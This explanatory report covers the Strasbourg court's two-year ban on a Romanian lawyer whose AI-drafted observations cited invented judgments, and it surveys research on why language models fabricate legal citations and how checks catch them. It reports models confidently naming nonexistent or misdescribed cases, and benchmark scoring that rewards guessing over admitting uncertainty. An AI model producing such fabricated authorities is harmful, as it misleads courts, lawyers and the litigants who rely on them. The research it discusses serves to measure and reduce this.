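# The European Court of Human Rights' two-year exclusion of a Romanian lawyer over AI-fabricated citations

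## The Court, its procedure and the decision of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg barred a Romanian lawyer from representing or otherwise assisting litigants before the Court for two years. She had used artificial intelligence tools to draft written arguments in a case, and the arguments cited judgments that do not exist and made-up paragraphs in real judgments. The seven judges dealing with the case had proposed the ban. The Court's staff announced it on 18 November in a press release, *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), and gave neither her name nor the title of the case.

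The member States of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union, set up the Court in 1959. It hears complaints that a State has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of 1950. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) sets out the procedure. A person, a non-governmental organisation or a group of individuals can lodge a complaint (an "application") and is then called the applicant. The respondent is always a State, and the applicant can also be a State. About 53,450 cases were pending at the start of 2026, 11% fewer than a year earlier, according to ECHR Blog's *The Court's Annual Report and Opening of the Judicial Year* (2026).

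Two judges mentioned below have the title of president. The judges of the Court elect the President of the Court for three years to direct the work of the whole institution. Mattias Guyomar held that office in July 2026, when he spoke at the launch described in the European Court of Human Rights' *A Court for All* (2026). Each application examined by a Chamber goes before seven judges. The Chamber has its own president, who settles day-to-day procedural questions in the case. The President of the Court takes no part in Chamber cases unless he or she is the judge elected in respect of the State concerned.

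The Registry is the Court's staff. The judges elect its head, the Registrar, for five years. The Registrar keeps the archives, handles all correspondence with the parties and answers questions from the press. The Registrar is also responsible for publishing the Court's judgments and decisions on HUDOC, its free public database. Anyone can look up a judgment there and read the paragraph that a lawyer has cited.

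### From application to judgment

An applicant begins by filling in the Registry's form with the facts, the alleged violations of the Convention, and an explanation of how the complaint meets the admissibility conditions. The main conditions are that the applicant has exhausted domestic remedies and applied in time. The applicant may attach up to 20 pages of further argument. The Court will normally not examine an application if the form is incomplete.

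The President of the Court assigns the application to one of the Sections, the standing groups to which the judges belong. If the applicant's own papers alone show that the complaint is inadmissible, a single judge can reject it, and that decision is final. Otherwise a judge rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case, normally decides whether it goes to a single judge, a Committee of three or a Chamber. The Chamber always includes the president of the Section and the judge elected in respect of the State concerned. The other members come from the Section in rotation.

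The Government usually has no part in the case until the Chamber, or the president of the Section, gives it notice of the application and invites it to reply in writing. The applicant may then answer the Government's reply. These written arguments are called the parties' "observations", and the Romanian lawyer's fabricated citations were in a document of this kind. Observations that arrive after the deadline stay out of the file unless the president of the Chamber admits them. The Chamber can hold a hearing, but only if it thinks it needs one. If there is no hearing, the observations are the applicant's main chance to answer the Government's case.

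The Chamber can deal with admissibility and merits together. If the parties do not settle and the complaint is admissible, the Chamber gives judgment and can award compensation if the applicant has properly claimed it. Either side then has three months to ask for a referral to the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges. A panel of five judges accepts the request only if the case raises a serious question about the Convention or a serious issue of general importance.

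### Who may speak for an applicant

Applicants can lodge an application without a lawyer. But once the Government has been notified of the application, Rule 36 § 2 provides that the applicant "should be represented" unless the president of the Chamber decides otherwise. Representation is compulsory at a hearing unless the applicant receives exceptional leave.

Rule 36 gives no reason for the change, but a likely one is that few people could manage the procedure after notice alone. From then on the applicant faces a Government, which acts through an official Agent and may also use advocates. The applicant must answer legal objections by a deadline and itemise any claim for compensation. Before notice, an applicant may write to the Court in an official language of any Convention State, including Romanian. Afterwards everything must be in English or French unless the president of the Chamber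 gives leave. The Court can grant legal aid to applicants who cannot pay, once the Government's observations have come in or the time for them has run out.

Under Rule 36 § 4 (a), a representative must be an advocate who is authorised to practise in any of the Convention States and lives in one of them, or another person whom the president of the Chamber approves. The representative must also have an adequate understanding of English or French. A former judge of the Court must wait two years after leaving office before acting in new applications. From 1 January 2027, the European Court of Human Rights' *Revised Practice Direction on the Institution of proceedings* (2026) will clarify when former Registry staff may act.

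The Court has no bar of its own. A Romanian advocate appears before it under a Romanian licence, which the Court cannot revoke. An exclusion stops the lawyer from acting before the Court, but the Romanian profession decides whether she may continue to practise in Romania.

### The tools and the fault

Generative AI tools, such as chatbots, write text on request, including legal argument. The text sometimes contains a fabricated citation, a reference to a case or passage that does not exist. People usually call such output a "hallucination", which *Beware of Use of AI in Legal Proceedings*, a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, defines as an incorrect or misleading result from an AI model.

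### The sequence of events

The Registry has given only two dates, both from the very end of the case. The lawyer, one of two representatives in the application, had filed observations drafted with AI tools at some earlier point. The Chamber found that much of the case-law in them was wrong, and checking the document took the Court considerable time.

Proceedings followed under Rule 44D, which allows the exclusion of a representative in exceptional circumstances. The Chamber asked for comments from the lawyer, the Romanian Government, the national association of Romanian bars and the bar association of the city of Iași. The Iași Bar sent none. The Court circulated the comments it received and invited replies. The Chamber then made a reasoned proposal to the President of the Court to exclude the lawyer for two years.

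The President approved the decision on 13 November 2026, and the Court issued a press release on 18 November. By around that date, the lawyer had received the decision with its reasons, and the Court had informed the applicants, the Government and both bar associations. The exclusion does not apply to the applicants' other representative, so it did not leave them without representation.

The length of this process is unknown. Several rounds of letters between Strasbourg, Bucharest and Iași would normally take months, but that is a guess. The Registry also did not say whether the two years run from 13 November or from the day the lawyer received the decision.

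### Who imposed the exclusion

Some press coverage gives the impression that the Chamber, which found the errors, also banned the lawyer. For example, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) quotes the Chamber's criticisms and reports that "the court" found the circumstances exceptional, but never mentions the President.

Under Rule 44D, a Chamber can only propose an exclusion, and the President of the Court decides whether to impose it. Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* described these roles correctly on 19 November. It is easy to attribute the decision to the Chamber by mistake, because nearly all the reasoning in the press release is the Chamber's. The Chamber assessed the errors, weighed the lawyer's explanation and concluded that the case was exceptional. The public knows only that the President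 approved the proposal, not whether he added reasons of his own or adopted the Chamber's.

The division of roles matters because the judges whose time the lawyer had wasted wrote the case against her, while someone who does not normally sit with them made the final decision.

### What is public

Almost everything known about the affair comes from a two-page press release. According to a standard notice at its foot, the Registry produced the release and it does not bind the Court. The authoritative text is the reasoned decision. The release is probably a careful summary, but its exact wording carries little legal weight.

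The English and French versions describe the scope of the exclusion differently. The English version bars her from representing or otherwise assisting "litigants". The French version, the European Court of Human Rights' *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026), uses *requérants*, which means applicants only. Unlike the English, it also specifies that the exclusion applies to both pending and future applications. Rule 44D uses the word "party", which includes a respondent State. The difference is probably small in practice, since a private lawyer in Iași will mostly act for applicants. But whether she could, for example, assist a Government before the Court during the two years depends on a text that outsiders have not seen.

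The Registry also withheld many details, perhaps on purpose. It did not identify the lawyer, the case or the AI tool. It described the errors as "numerous" without giving a count, and did not indicate how long the observations were. The views of the Government and the national bar association on the proposed exclusion are not public, nor is the Chamber's vote, if the judges were divided. The Registry also did not say what happened to the faulty observations or whether the applicants had a chance to replace them.

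No published text of the reasoned decision had been found by early December 2026, though HUDOC may hold one. Later coverage has added nothing to the official account. *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ* (2026), published by the Ukrainian legal outlet Закон і Бізнес on 23 November, still relied on the Court's announcement alone.

It is unclear whether the Court must publish the decision. Rule 44D requires reasons and requires the Court to inform the lawyer, the Government and the bar associations, but does not mention the public. Rule 104A requires the publication on HUDOC of "all decisions", with a few exceptions for minor ones, and exclusion orders are not among the exceptions. However, Rule 1 defines "Court" as the various formations of judges, from the full Court down to a single judge, and leaves out the President acting alone. The Registry could therefore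 argue that an order of the President is not a decision of the Court under Rule 104A. This argument is rather technical, and nothing suggests that the Registry has made it.

The observations may, in theory, be easier to obtain. Under Rule 33, documents filed by the parties are open to the public unless the president of the Chamber restricts access for a reason such as protecting private life. But an outsider would first need to know which case to ask for.

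## What the Chamber found in the lawyer's submissions

According to the European Court of Human Rights, the observations contained invented cases and invented paragraphs, and also cited real case-law that was irrelevant to the lawyer's point or plainly contradicted it. The Court introduces this list of errors with "included", so there may have been others.

### How the errors mislead

A lawyer who cites a judgment is telling the judges that the European Court of Human Rights has already accepted a point and that they can rely on it again. Strasbourg citations are precise enough for anyone to check this. A typical one, from the Court's *Stevančević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017), reads "Bekauri v. Georgia (preliminary objection), no. 14102/02, § 24, 10 April 2012". It gives the parties, application number, paragraph and date.

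An invented case makes an argument appear to have legal support that it lacks. The citation can look normal because a language model can produce text in the form of a citation whether or not the case exists. But an invented case is also the easiest of these errors to find, because its application number leads to nothing on HUDOC or to a different case.

Fictitious paragraphs are harder to catch because the judgment exists and its title, number and date are correct, so the reader has to open it and check the paragraph. A judge who knows the case well may be less inclined to do so, since the familiar name makes the passage seem reliable. It is unclear what form the fiction took here. A lawyer might cite paragraph 140 of a judgment that ends at paragraph 95, which is obvious once the text is open, or attribute an invented sentence to a real paragraph about something else.

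Citations of real case-law that does not support the argument take the most reading to detect. The case and the paragraph may both exist, and the lawyer may even have quoted them correctly. In *Stevančević*, for example, a former army officer complained that he could not get back his flat in Sarajevo, but did not mention that he had received compensation for it more than two years before he applied. The Court rejected the application as an abuse of the right to apply. If a lawyer cited that decision to show that applicants may leave out compensation they have already received, the case would be real and on the right subject, and only someone who read the reasoning would discover that the Court had decided the opposite.

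So a lawyer who typed every case title into HUDOC, and did nothing more, would have removed the invented cases and filed everything else.

The Chamber objected to case-law that had no bearing on the point or that "plainly" contradicted it (*manifestement* in the French version). That is much worse than reading a judgment generously. Arguing for a generous reading is a normal part of a lawyer's job, and the Chamber's wording seems to allow it.

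Other courts have also received submissions that mix invented cases with misused real ones. The Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* reports that a lawyer in Canada cited four cases, of which three did not exist and the fourth contradicted her argument. *The Czech Constitutional Court imposed a fine on a lawyer*, from IRPA, an Italian research institute on public administration, describes a complaint that cited 12 decisions of the Czech and Strasbourg courts. A substantial portion did not exist, and the lawyer had grossly misinterpreted some of the decisions.

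The Registry's summary does not rank these errors by seriousness. ComplexDiscovery, writing about a different case, reports a tribunal's remark that harm and culpability may differ between citing authorities that never existed and giving incorrect citations to real ones. That is surely right for a mistyped date, but less obvious for an invented paragraph in a real judgment, which is as false as an invented case and more likely to get past a busy reader.

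### The lawyer's explanation and the Chamber's answer

The lawyer acknowledged that she had drafted the observations with AI tools. She described the mistakes as "inaccuracies" and "citation errors", and admitted that she had not sufficiently checked all the case-law.

A lawyer can correct an ordinary citation error, such as a wrong date or paragraph number, without weakening the argument. But an argument loses its support if the cited case does not exist or the judgment contradicts the argument. There is no correct reference for a nonexistent case, and an accurate reference to a contradictory judgment would only make the contradiction easier to see.

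The Chamber rejected her description and found "a pattern of numerous, repeated, substantive errors", which it contrasted with isolated citation mistakes. "Substantive" presumably means the errors affected the content of the legal argument and not just the form of the references.

The European Court of Human Rights' French version has no equivalent of "pattern" and refers only to *erreurs substantielles répétées* (repeated substantive errors). It is harsher elsewhere, describing the observations as *remplies d'erreurs* (full of errors) where the English says they "contained numerous errors". The French wording does not support the idea that the Chamber had looked at how this lawyer generally worked, which the English word "pattern" could suggest. Both versions describe a single set of observations, and neither mentions any earlier filing of hers.

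On the checking, the two sides were closer than they may appear. "Not sufficiently checked all the case-law" could mean that she looked at every reference too quickly, or that she looked at some and skipped others. The Chamber called the admission an understatement, and found that for certain references she had made no checks whatsoever. It did not call the admission false. (The French word is *euphémisme*, which may sound like a stronger accusation to an English reader but is an ordinary French way of calling something an understatement.)

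The judges inferred, at least in part from the errors, that the lawyer had not checked her submissions. Many of the errors were repetitive, and a cursory look at HUDOC would have revealed them. If she had looked, she would presumably have taken them out. The repetition strengthens the inference, since each recurrence was another chance to spot the problem.

The inference is good for invented cases, because even a careless check would show that they don't exist. It is weaker for real judgments that did not support the argument, because a lawyer can confirm that such a judgment exists, skim it and still misunderstand it. The Chamber suitably limited its finding to "certain" references and described "many" of the errors, not all of them, as easy to detect.

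A lawyer might also notice an obvious error and file the document anyway, but the Registry's account contains no finding that this happened. The Chamber treated the case as a failure to check, and the lawyer's candour about using AI may have helped her here. The Canadian lawyer, by contrast, denied in court that she had written her document with ChatGPT, then blamed her staff and later a law student, and finally admitted to the Law Society of Ontario that she had prepared it herself.

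### The duty she broke

After rejecting the lawyer's explanation, the Chamber assessed her conduct against the standards it expects of a representative. Romania's Law no. 51/1995 on the legal profession, the profession's own rules and the Court's case-law require lawyers to act as reasonably competent professionals. Before the Court, they must also show "a high level of professional prudence". The Chamber took this to mean that she should have independently and carefully checked every reference and argument from the AI tools against authoritative sources such as HUDOC.

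The word "independently" probably rules out asking the same chatbot whether its cases are real. The duty covers arguments as well as references, so checking that every cited case exists is not enough.

The phrase about prudence predates generative AI. In *Stevančević*, the European Court of Human Rights told lawyers that they must show this level of prudence, inquire diligently into all the details of a case and spare the Court complaints without merit. Neither the applicant nor his lawyer, the Court noted, seemed to have checked whether the compensation had reached the applicant's bank account. The Romanian lawyer's failure was similar, since both lawyers put something before the Court without a simple check that would have shown it to be wrong. A later decision of the Court repeats the passage, citing *Stevančević*. The Registry does not say which judgments the Chamber relied on in 2026,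 but the shared wording makes this line of cases a likely source.

The two language versions describe the breach differently. In the English version, the lawyer fell short of duties "imposed by the Court", which "are also found in domestic law". In the French version, she failed to meet the obligations that national law and the Court required of her, which comes closer to a finding that she broke Romanian law. The difference could matter in Iași, where a disciplinary body might want to know whether the Court has already found a breach of Romanian law or has only remarked that the Romanian rules are similar. The reasoned decision may be clearer.

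### The harm to the administration of justice

The Chamber then found that the lawyer's conduct had caused "prejudice to the administration of justice", meaning it had damaged the Court's ability to do its work. This prejudice included the time spent on checking the observations, the exclusion proceedings and the extensive correspondence with other bodies. The Chamber considered all this work incompatible with the Court's real functions under the Convention.

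A cursory check would have exposed many of the errors, but verification probably took so long because finding a few invented cases makes every other reference in the document suspect. The Court's staff or judges also had to open the genuine judgments, find the cited paragraphs and compare them with the argument, which the lawyer had not done herself.

The other two items, the exclusion proceedings and the letters, are less convincing as evidence of how serious the fault was. They resulted from her conduct, but any exclusion under Rule 44D would produce them, however grave or trivial the reason, so they cannot help to distinguish an exceptional case from an ordinary one. The time spent on verification probably deserves most of the weight because it can help to make that distinction.

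The wording about real functions also comes from earlier case-law. In *Stevančević*, the Court used it about badly founded complaints and abusive conduct that create "gratuitous work", and cited decisions from 2007 and 2011. In that case, the complaint itself wasted the Court's time. The Romanian application may have been sound, and the Court had at least not rejected it on the applicant's papers alone. So the Chamber seems to have applied the idea to bad arguments in a case that may well have deserved the Court's attention.

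This is fairly plausible. In a guide for lawyers, the European Court of Human Rights links proper pleading to its ability to deliver good judgments despite its large caseload. National judges complain of the same burden. Lawyers Weekly's *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing entirely fictitious AI-generated cases* describes a British asylum appeal in which a barrister's fictitious and irrelevant citations were an "unnecessary drain on the tribunal's time".

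In its account, the Registry does not suggest that the fabricated citations misled the judges or appeared in any ruling. It also does not discuss harm to the applicants, whose written case relied partly on law that did not exist. The full decision may cover their interests, but the published findings concern the Court's time.

### From the findings to "exceptional circumstances"

Neither the English text of Rule 44D nor the French, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Règlement de la Cour*, defines "exceptional circumstances".

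According to the Registry's press release, the Chamber found that, "all things considered", the lawyer's conduct met the threshold. The Registry reports no test and does not indicate which finding was decisive. The number and nature of the errors presumably counted for a lot, because they go beyond ordinary slips. The lawyer did not check some of the references at all, which makes it difficult to blame the tool. The Registry does not report whether her mild description of her mistakes also counted against her, which would be useful to know because other lawyers in her position will have to decide how frankly to answer the Court.

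*Stevančević* only partly supports the Chamber's conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights warned there that "willful or negligent misuse" of its resources could lead to bans on individual lawyers, so the Chamber did not need to show that the Romanian lawyer meant to deceive anyone. But the warning applied to misuse that "occurs systematically", which most naturally means conduct across several cases, and the public findings concern one document. The Chamber may have thought that repetition within a single document was enough, which would explain the emphasis on a "pattern". Or it may have thought that Rule 44D does not require systematic misuse. The text of the rule does not mention it, and *Stevančević* referred to a different provision.

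The European Court of Human Rights' rules also let the president of a Chamber refuse misleading submissions or remove a lawyer from a single case. Removal from one case, like a ban from all cases, requires "exceptional circumstances", so the finding that the circumstances were exceptional does not on its own explain why the Chamber proposed the wider ban. The Chamber must have had a further reason, which the Registry has not reported.

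### Unchecked text, not the use of AI

The Chamber held that the lawyer should have checked what the AI tools produced before she filed it, which implies that lawyers may use such tools. The titles of both press releases refer to "unverified" citations (*non vérifiées*), and the Registry does not report any criticism of her for failing to tell the Court that she had used AI. The findings therefore do not support the impression some headlines might leave that the Court banned her for using AI.

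French courts seem to take a similar view. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using generative AI is not in itself punishable in France, because no rule of law prohibits it as a support for legal argument. The administrative tribunal in Grenoble did call one such tool "totally unsuitable" for drafting a motion, though this did not affect its ruling. The Chamber's published findings contain no comparable assessment of AI.

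On the Chamber's reasoning, the lawyer would have broken the same duty if she had copied the citations from a colleague's old brief without checking them. It should also follow that a lawyer who drafts with AI and then checks everything has done nothing wrong, though it is uncertain what "everything" includes. Anyone with access to HUDOC can show that a lawyer did not check a citation, but it is much harder to show that she did not check an argument that is merely weak and cites only real cases.

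## How language models produce false citations and how a check finds them

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next "token" (a word or part of a word). The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large amount of writing until its predictions resemble what people wrote. When a chatbot without a search tool writes a citation, it generates the case name and number by this same process, without looking them up.

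Strasbourg citations are easy for a language model to imitate because they follow a predictable format. For example, "M.P. and Others v. Greece, no. 2068/24", from the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026), consists of the applicant's name, "v.", the name of one of a few dozen States, "no.", some digits, a slash and two more digits. A date and a paragraph number complete the citation. Only a few kinds of token make sense at each point, and the sequence appears many times in the legal text used to train a model.

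The judgments are just as regular. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025), a computer science paper, reprints the openings of two of them, which have almost the same wording apart from the names, numbers and dates. Mr Hasslund lodged application no. 36244/06 against Denmark in August 2006, and Mr Stępniak lodged no. 29366/03 against Poland in July 2003, so the digits after the slash give the year. A model can learn that rule, but nothing about Mr Hasslund or his complaint explains why his number is 36244 and not 36245. Either the model has retained that number from its training or it produces digits that look right, and the format is the same in both cases.

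Once a draft contains a false citation, the model uses it to predict the rest of the text and can easily repeat it a few pages later. This may be why many of the Romanian lawyer's errors were repetitive, although the Registry did not describe the repetition.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer the best-known recent explanation. Three of the four work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They begin with a sorting task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's errors in writing and its errors in sorting are linked:

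error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible false ones. V/E is tiny for details such as an application number, which has one right answer and thousands of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by simply rescaling its probabilities. So a model that cannot distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will also write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

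Language models are most prone to error on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many items in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The share of facts seen once therefore mainly indicates how much the model has never seen. Two of the four researchers had published a narrower version of the result, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

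Strasbourg case-law probably fits this description. Lawyers and scholars cite the leading judgments constantly, while a judgment on a narrow point may appear in only a handful of documents, and the content of its 63rd paragraph in fewer still. In early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) noticed that models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially popular, much-discussed ones. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) supports the same pattern, reporting that 66.9% of the precedents that models mentioned were false, against 14.8% of the laws. Textbooks repeat the articles of a code far more often than they repeat most precedents, which would explain the gap, though the test was not designed to show this.

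Fabrication is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate anything. After the first stage of training, developers train the model further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and could in principle teach it to admit ignorance. This further training has only partly worked, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to measure progress.

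Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of getting an application number right, it scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so guessing is the better policy however poor the odds. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, and "I don't know" is much better. With that penalty, guessing improves the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state such a threshold in their instructions. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave some.

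This argument about incentives proves what a model that maximised its score would do, but not how far any developer's training has produced such a model. Still, models asked for legal authorities do behave in much this way. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search tools on about 24,000 questions based on 1,000 American judgments. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the poor answers to requests for cases named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty.

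That figure should be discounted somewhat because the instructions told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly. When Chen and colleagues added instructions about uncertainty, the models fabricated somewhat less but were no better at finding the right citations. A lawyer who tells a chatbot not to invent cases can therefore expect some improvement, but not a reliable list.

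### Measured error rates

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT produces false citations when asked for legal documents. The researchers gave 92 requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT's default free model, from late 2023 to late 2025. The requests imitated American court filings in which judges had found fabricated citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in two case-law databases. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference.

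About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). OpenAI has released newer models since, so the 6.57% figure does not describe its latest models at the end of 2026. But the increase undermines the idea that each new model will be more reliable than the last.

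The obscurity of the cited cases does not explain the rise. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did and choose less famous ones, but the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate. Something else must have changed, and the experiment does not show what.

These percentages also understate the total error rate, because a real case cited for something it does not support counted as correct. Chen and colleagues set a much harder task, asking models to name the authorities that a court had actually relied on, and the best model scored under 7 out of 100. A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, so this score does not mean that 93% of the answers were invented.

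*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the evaluation company Vals AI, tested whole answers to 200 questions of American law. It put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products in July 2025, and to lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On the questions they answered, ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the legal products between 78% and 81%. On the overall mark, which also covered the quality of the sources and the presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

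AI tools can be better at legal research than lawyers who work without them and still get something wrong in roughly one answer in five. The comparison calls for some caution because companies could withdraw their products before publication, some of them were customers of Vals AI, and the lawyers lost marks for short answers. The study also did not test finding sources to support a particular argument, which lawyers do when writing observations.

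Older figures still circulate, but they are much worse and now mainly of historical interest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about American federal cases.

There seems to be no comparable measurement for Strasbourg case-law. In the closest experiment, Raina and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen took 30 recent cases on freedom of expression, gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from each judgment, and asked it to reason its way to a result. The model referred to about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with about 13 for the Court, and every paragraph number was real. But it had been given those paragraphs, along with the list of precedents the Court had used, so it never had to produce a case name from memory. The experiment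 shows that a current model can refer accurately to a text it has been given. It is still unknown how often the model would invent a Strasbourg case without such a text.

Even a low error rate matters in a document with many citations. Suppose that observations contain 40 citations, each with an independent 3% chance of being false. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97^40, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one false citation is about 70%. At the 1.23% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, it would be about 39%, and at the 6.57% rate for GPT-5.1, about 93%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that makes one error on an obscure topic is likely to make several. More documents would therefore have no false citations than these figures suggest, but those with any would have more of them.

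### What search changes

Many legal products, and now many general chatbots, search a database or the web before they answer. The software retrieves passages that seem relevant and adds them to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce invented cases because the model can copy a case's name and number from a real document. But the search can still return the wrong document, and even when it finds the right one, the model can misdescribe it.

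Both happened in the first systematic test of such products, by Magesh and colleagues. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) describes how they ran more than 200 queries on tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and the published version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The companies have since released new products, so the rates are out of date, but the examples are still instructive. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* recounts how one tool presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", the same tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name.

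Newer research separates these faults more carefully. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write research reports on 72 questions of Chinese law. They scored each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the point made, then multiplied the three scores so that a citation had to do well on all of them. One model averaged 0.774 without search, 0.795 when it could search legislation, and 0.743 when it could also search cases.

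With both kinds of search, the score for existence rose slightly, from 0.901 without search to 0.911. The score for faithful description fell from 0.949 to 0.920, and the score for support for the point fell from 0.908 to 0.875. These two scores probably fell partly because the model cited more cases, which are harder to summarise than articles of a statute. It cited only 4 cases in all its reports without search, and 146 with case search. But a lawyer in Strasbourg needs the model to summarise cases, because the argument there depends on earlier judgments.

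Search does not help every model either. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and found that 27 did better with a search tool and six did worse. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10. On research tasks outside law, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the pages that systems linked to supported their claims 78% to 94% of the time. In April 2026, an American appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a current Thomson Reuters product, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

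### Checking a citation on HUDOC

Observations for a prisoner might contain this invented sentence: "Prisons must hand over printed articles sent to inmates (Tergek v. Türkiye, § 63)." *Tergek* is a real judgment, one of the Copenhagen researchers' 30 cases. The sentence is wrong, but finding that out takes several steps.

To check that a case exists, the lawyer searches HUDOC for its name and, if the draft gives one, its application number. This step catches wholly invented cases, but *Tergek* exists and passes. The number is the safer search term because spellings vary and older judgments have "Turkey" where newer ones have "Türkiye". An empty result does not quite prove that a case was invented, because the Court does not publish every minor decision, but nobody should cite a decision they cannot find and read.

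**Do the number and date match?** A model can attach a real name to another case's number. If the draft gave *Tergek* the number 36244/06, a HUDOC search for that number would return Mr Hasslund's complaint against Denmark. Liu and colleagues found the same fault in American citations, where a genuine reference led to a case with a different name. A wrong date can also reveal a false citation. HUDOC published *Tergek* in April 2025 or later, so a citation dating it to 2019 would be false. When both a Chamber and the Grand Chamber have given judgment in the same case, the date shows which judgment is cited, and the two may disagree.

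**Does the paragraph exist?** Once the judgment is open, the lawyer can scroll to § 63 in a few seconds. This catches a reference to a paragraph beyond the end of the text. *Tergek* also passes this check.

**Does the paragraph support the claim?** The sentence fails this step. According to Raina and colleagues' summary, in § 63 the Court distinguished printouts and photocopies from officially published books and periodicals. It accepted that outsiders could hide messages in large numbers of printouts and that it would be unreasonable to expect prison staff to examine them all. It found the restriction proportionate, the opposite of the claim in the sentence. This step catches invented content attributed to real paragraphs, irrelevant cases, and cases that contradict the argument.

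The lawyer also has to notice whose view a paragraph reports. Strasbourg judgments describe what the national courts decided and what the parties argued before they reach the Court's own assessment. In *Tergek*, a lower Turkish court had found the restriction unlawful, and the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned that ruling. An accurate quotation from the judgment's account of the lower court's ruling would therefore be misleading. GPT-5.4 came close to this mistake, and Raina and colleagues criticise it for giving weight to the lower court's finding.

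**Is it still good law?** Finally, the lawyer looks for later judgments that cite the case and checks whether the Grand Chamber has taken it up. This catches citations that describe a judgment accurately but rely on a position the Court has since abandoned. A judgment's account of national law can also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The Thai figure may not apply elsewhere, but a Strasbourg judgment from 2005 is a poor source for current Turkish or Romanian law.

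Checking a citation's name, number, date and paragraph is mechanical and probably takes a minute or two. It is also easier for Strasbourg cases than for American ones, because free databases in the United States are incomplete and Liu and colleagues often needed a commercial one. This supports the Chamber's remark that a cursory look at HUDOC would have exposed many of the lawyer's errors. Reading the judgments to see whether they support the argument takes more work, and could take a day or more for 40 citations.

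### What automated checkers can do

Software can do some of this checking, most simply by looking up each citation in a database and flagging those it cannot find. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) concludes that such flags are usually right if the database is nearly complete, but that the method misses many false citations. With an incomplete database, it also flags real cases. HUDOC should be a good database for such a checker because it is the Court's own collection.

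More advanced checkers use a language model that searches databases and reads the judgments. Liu and colleagues tested several such systems on excerpts from real American briefs, in which they had planted errors, and on some false case summaries written by earlier models. A system built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. One built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained an error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

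Most of the systems found over 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They did worst on wrong page references, of which the GPT-5 system caught only 52.8%, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A checker for HUDOC ought to do better here because Strasbourg judgments have numbered paragraphs that anyone can see, but nobody seems to have tested one.

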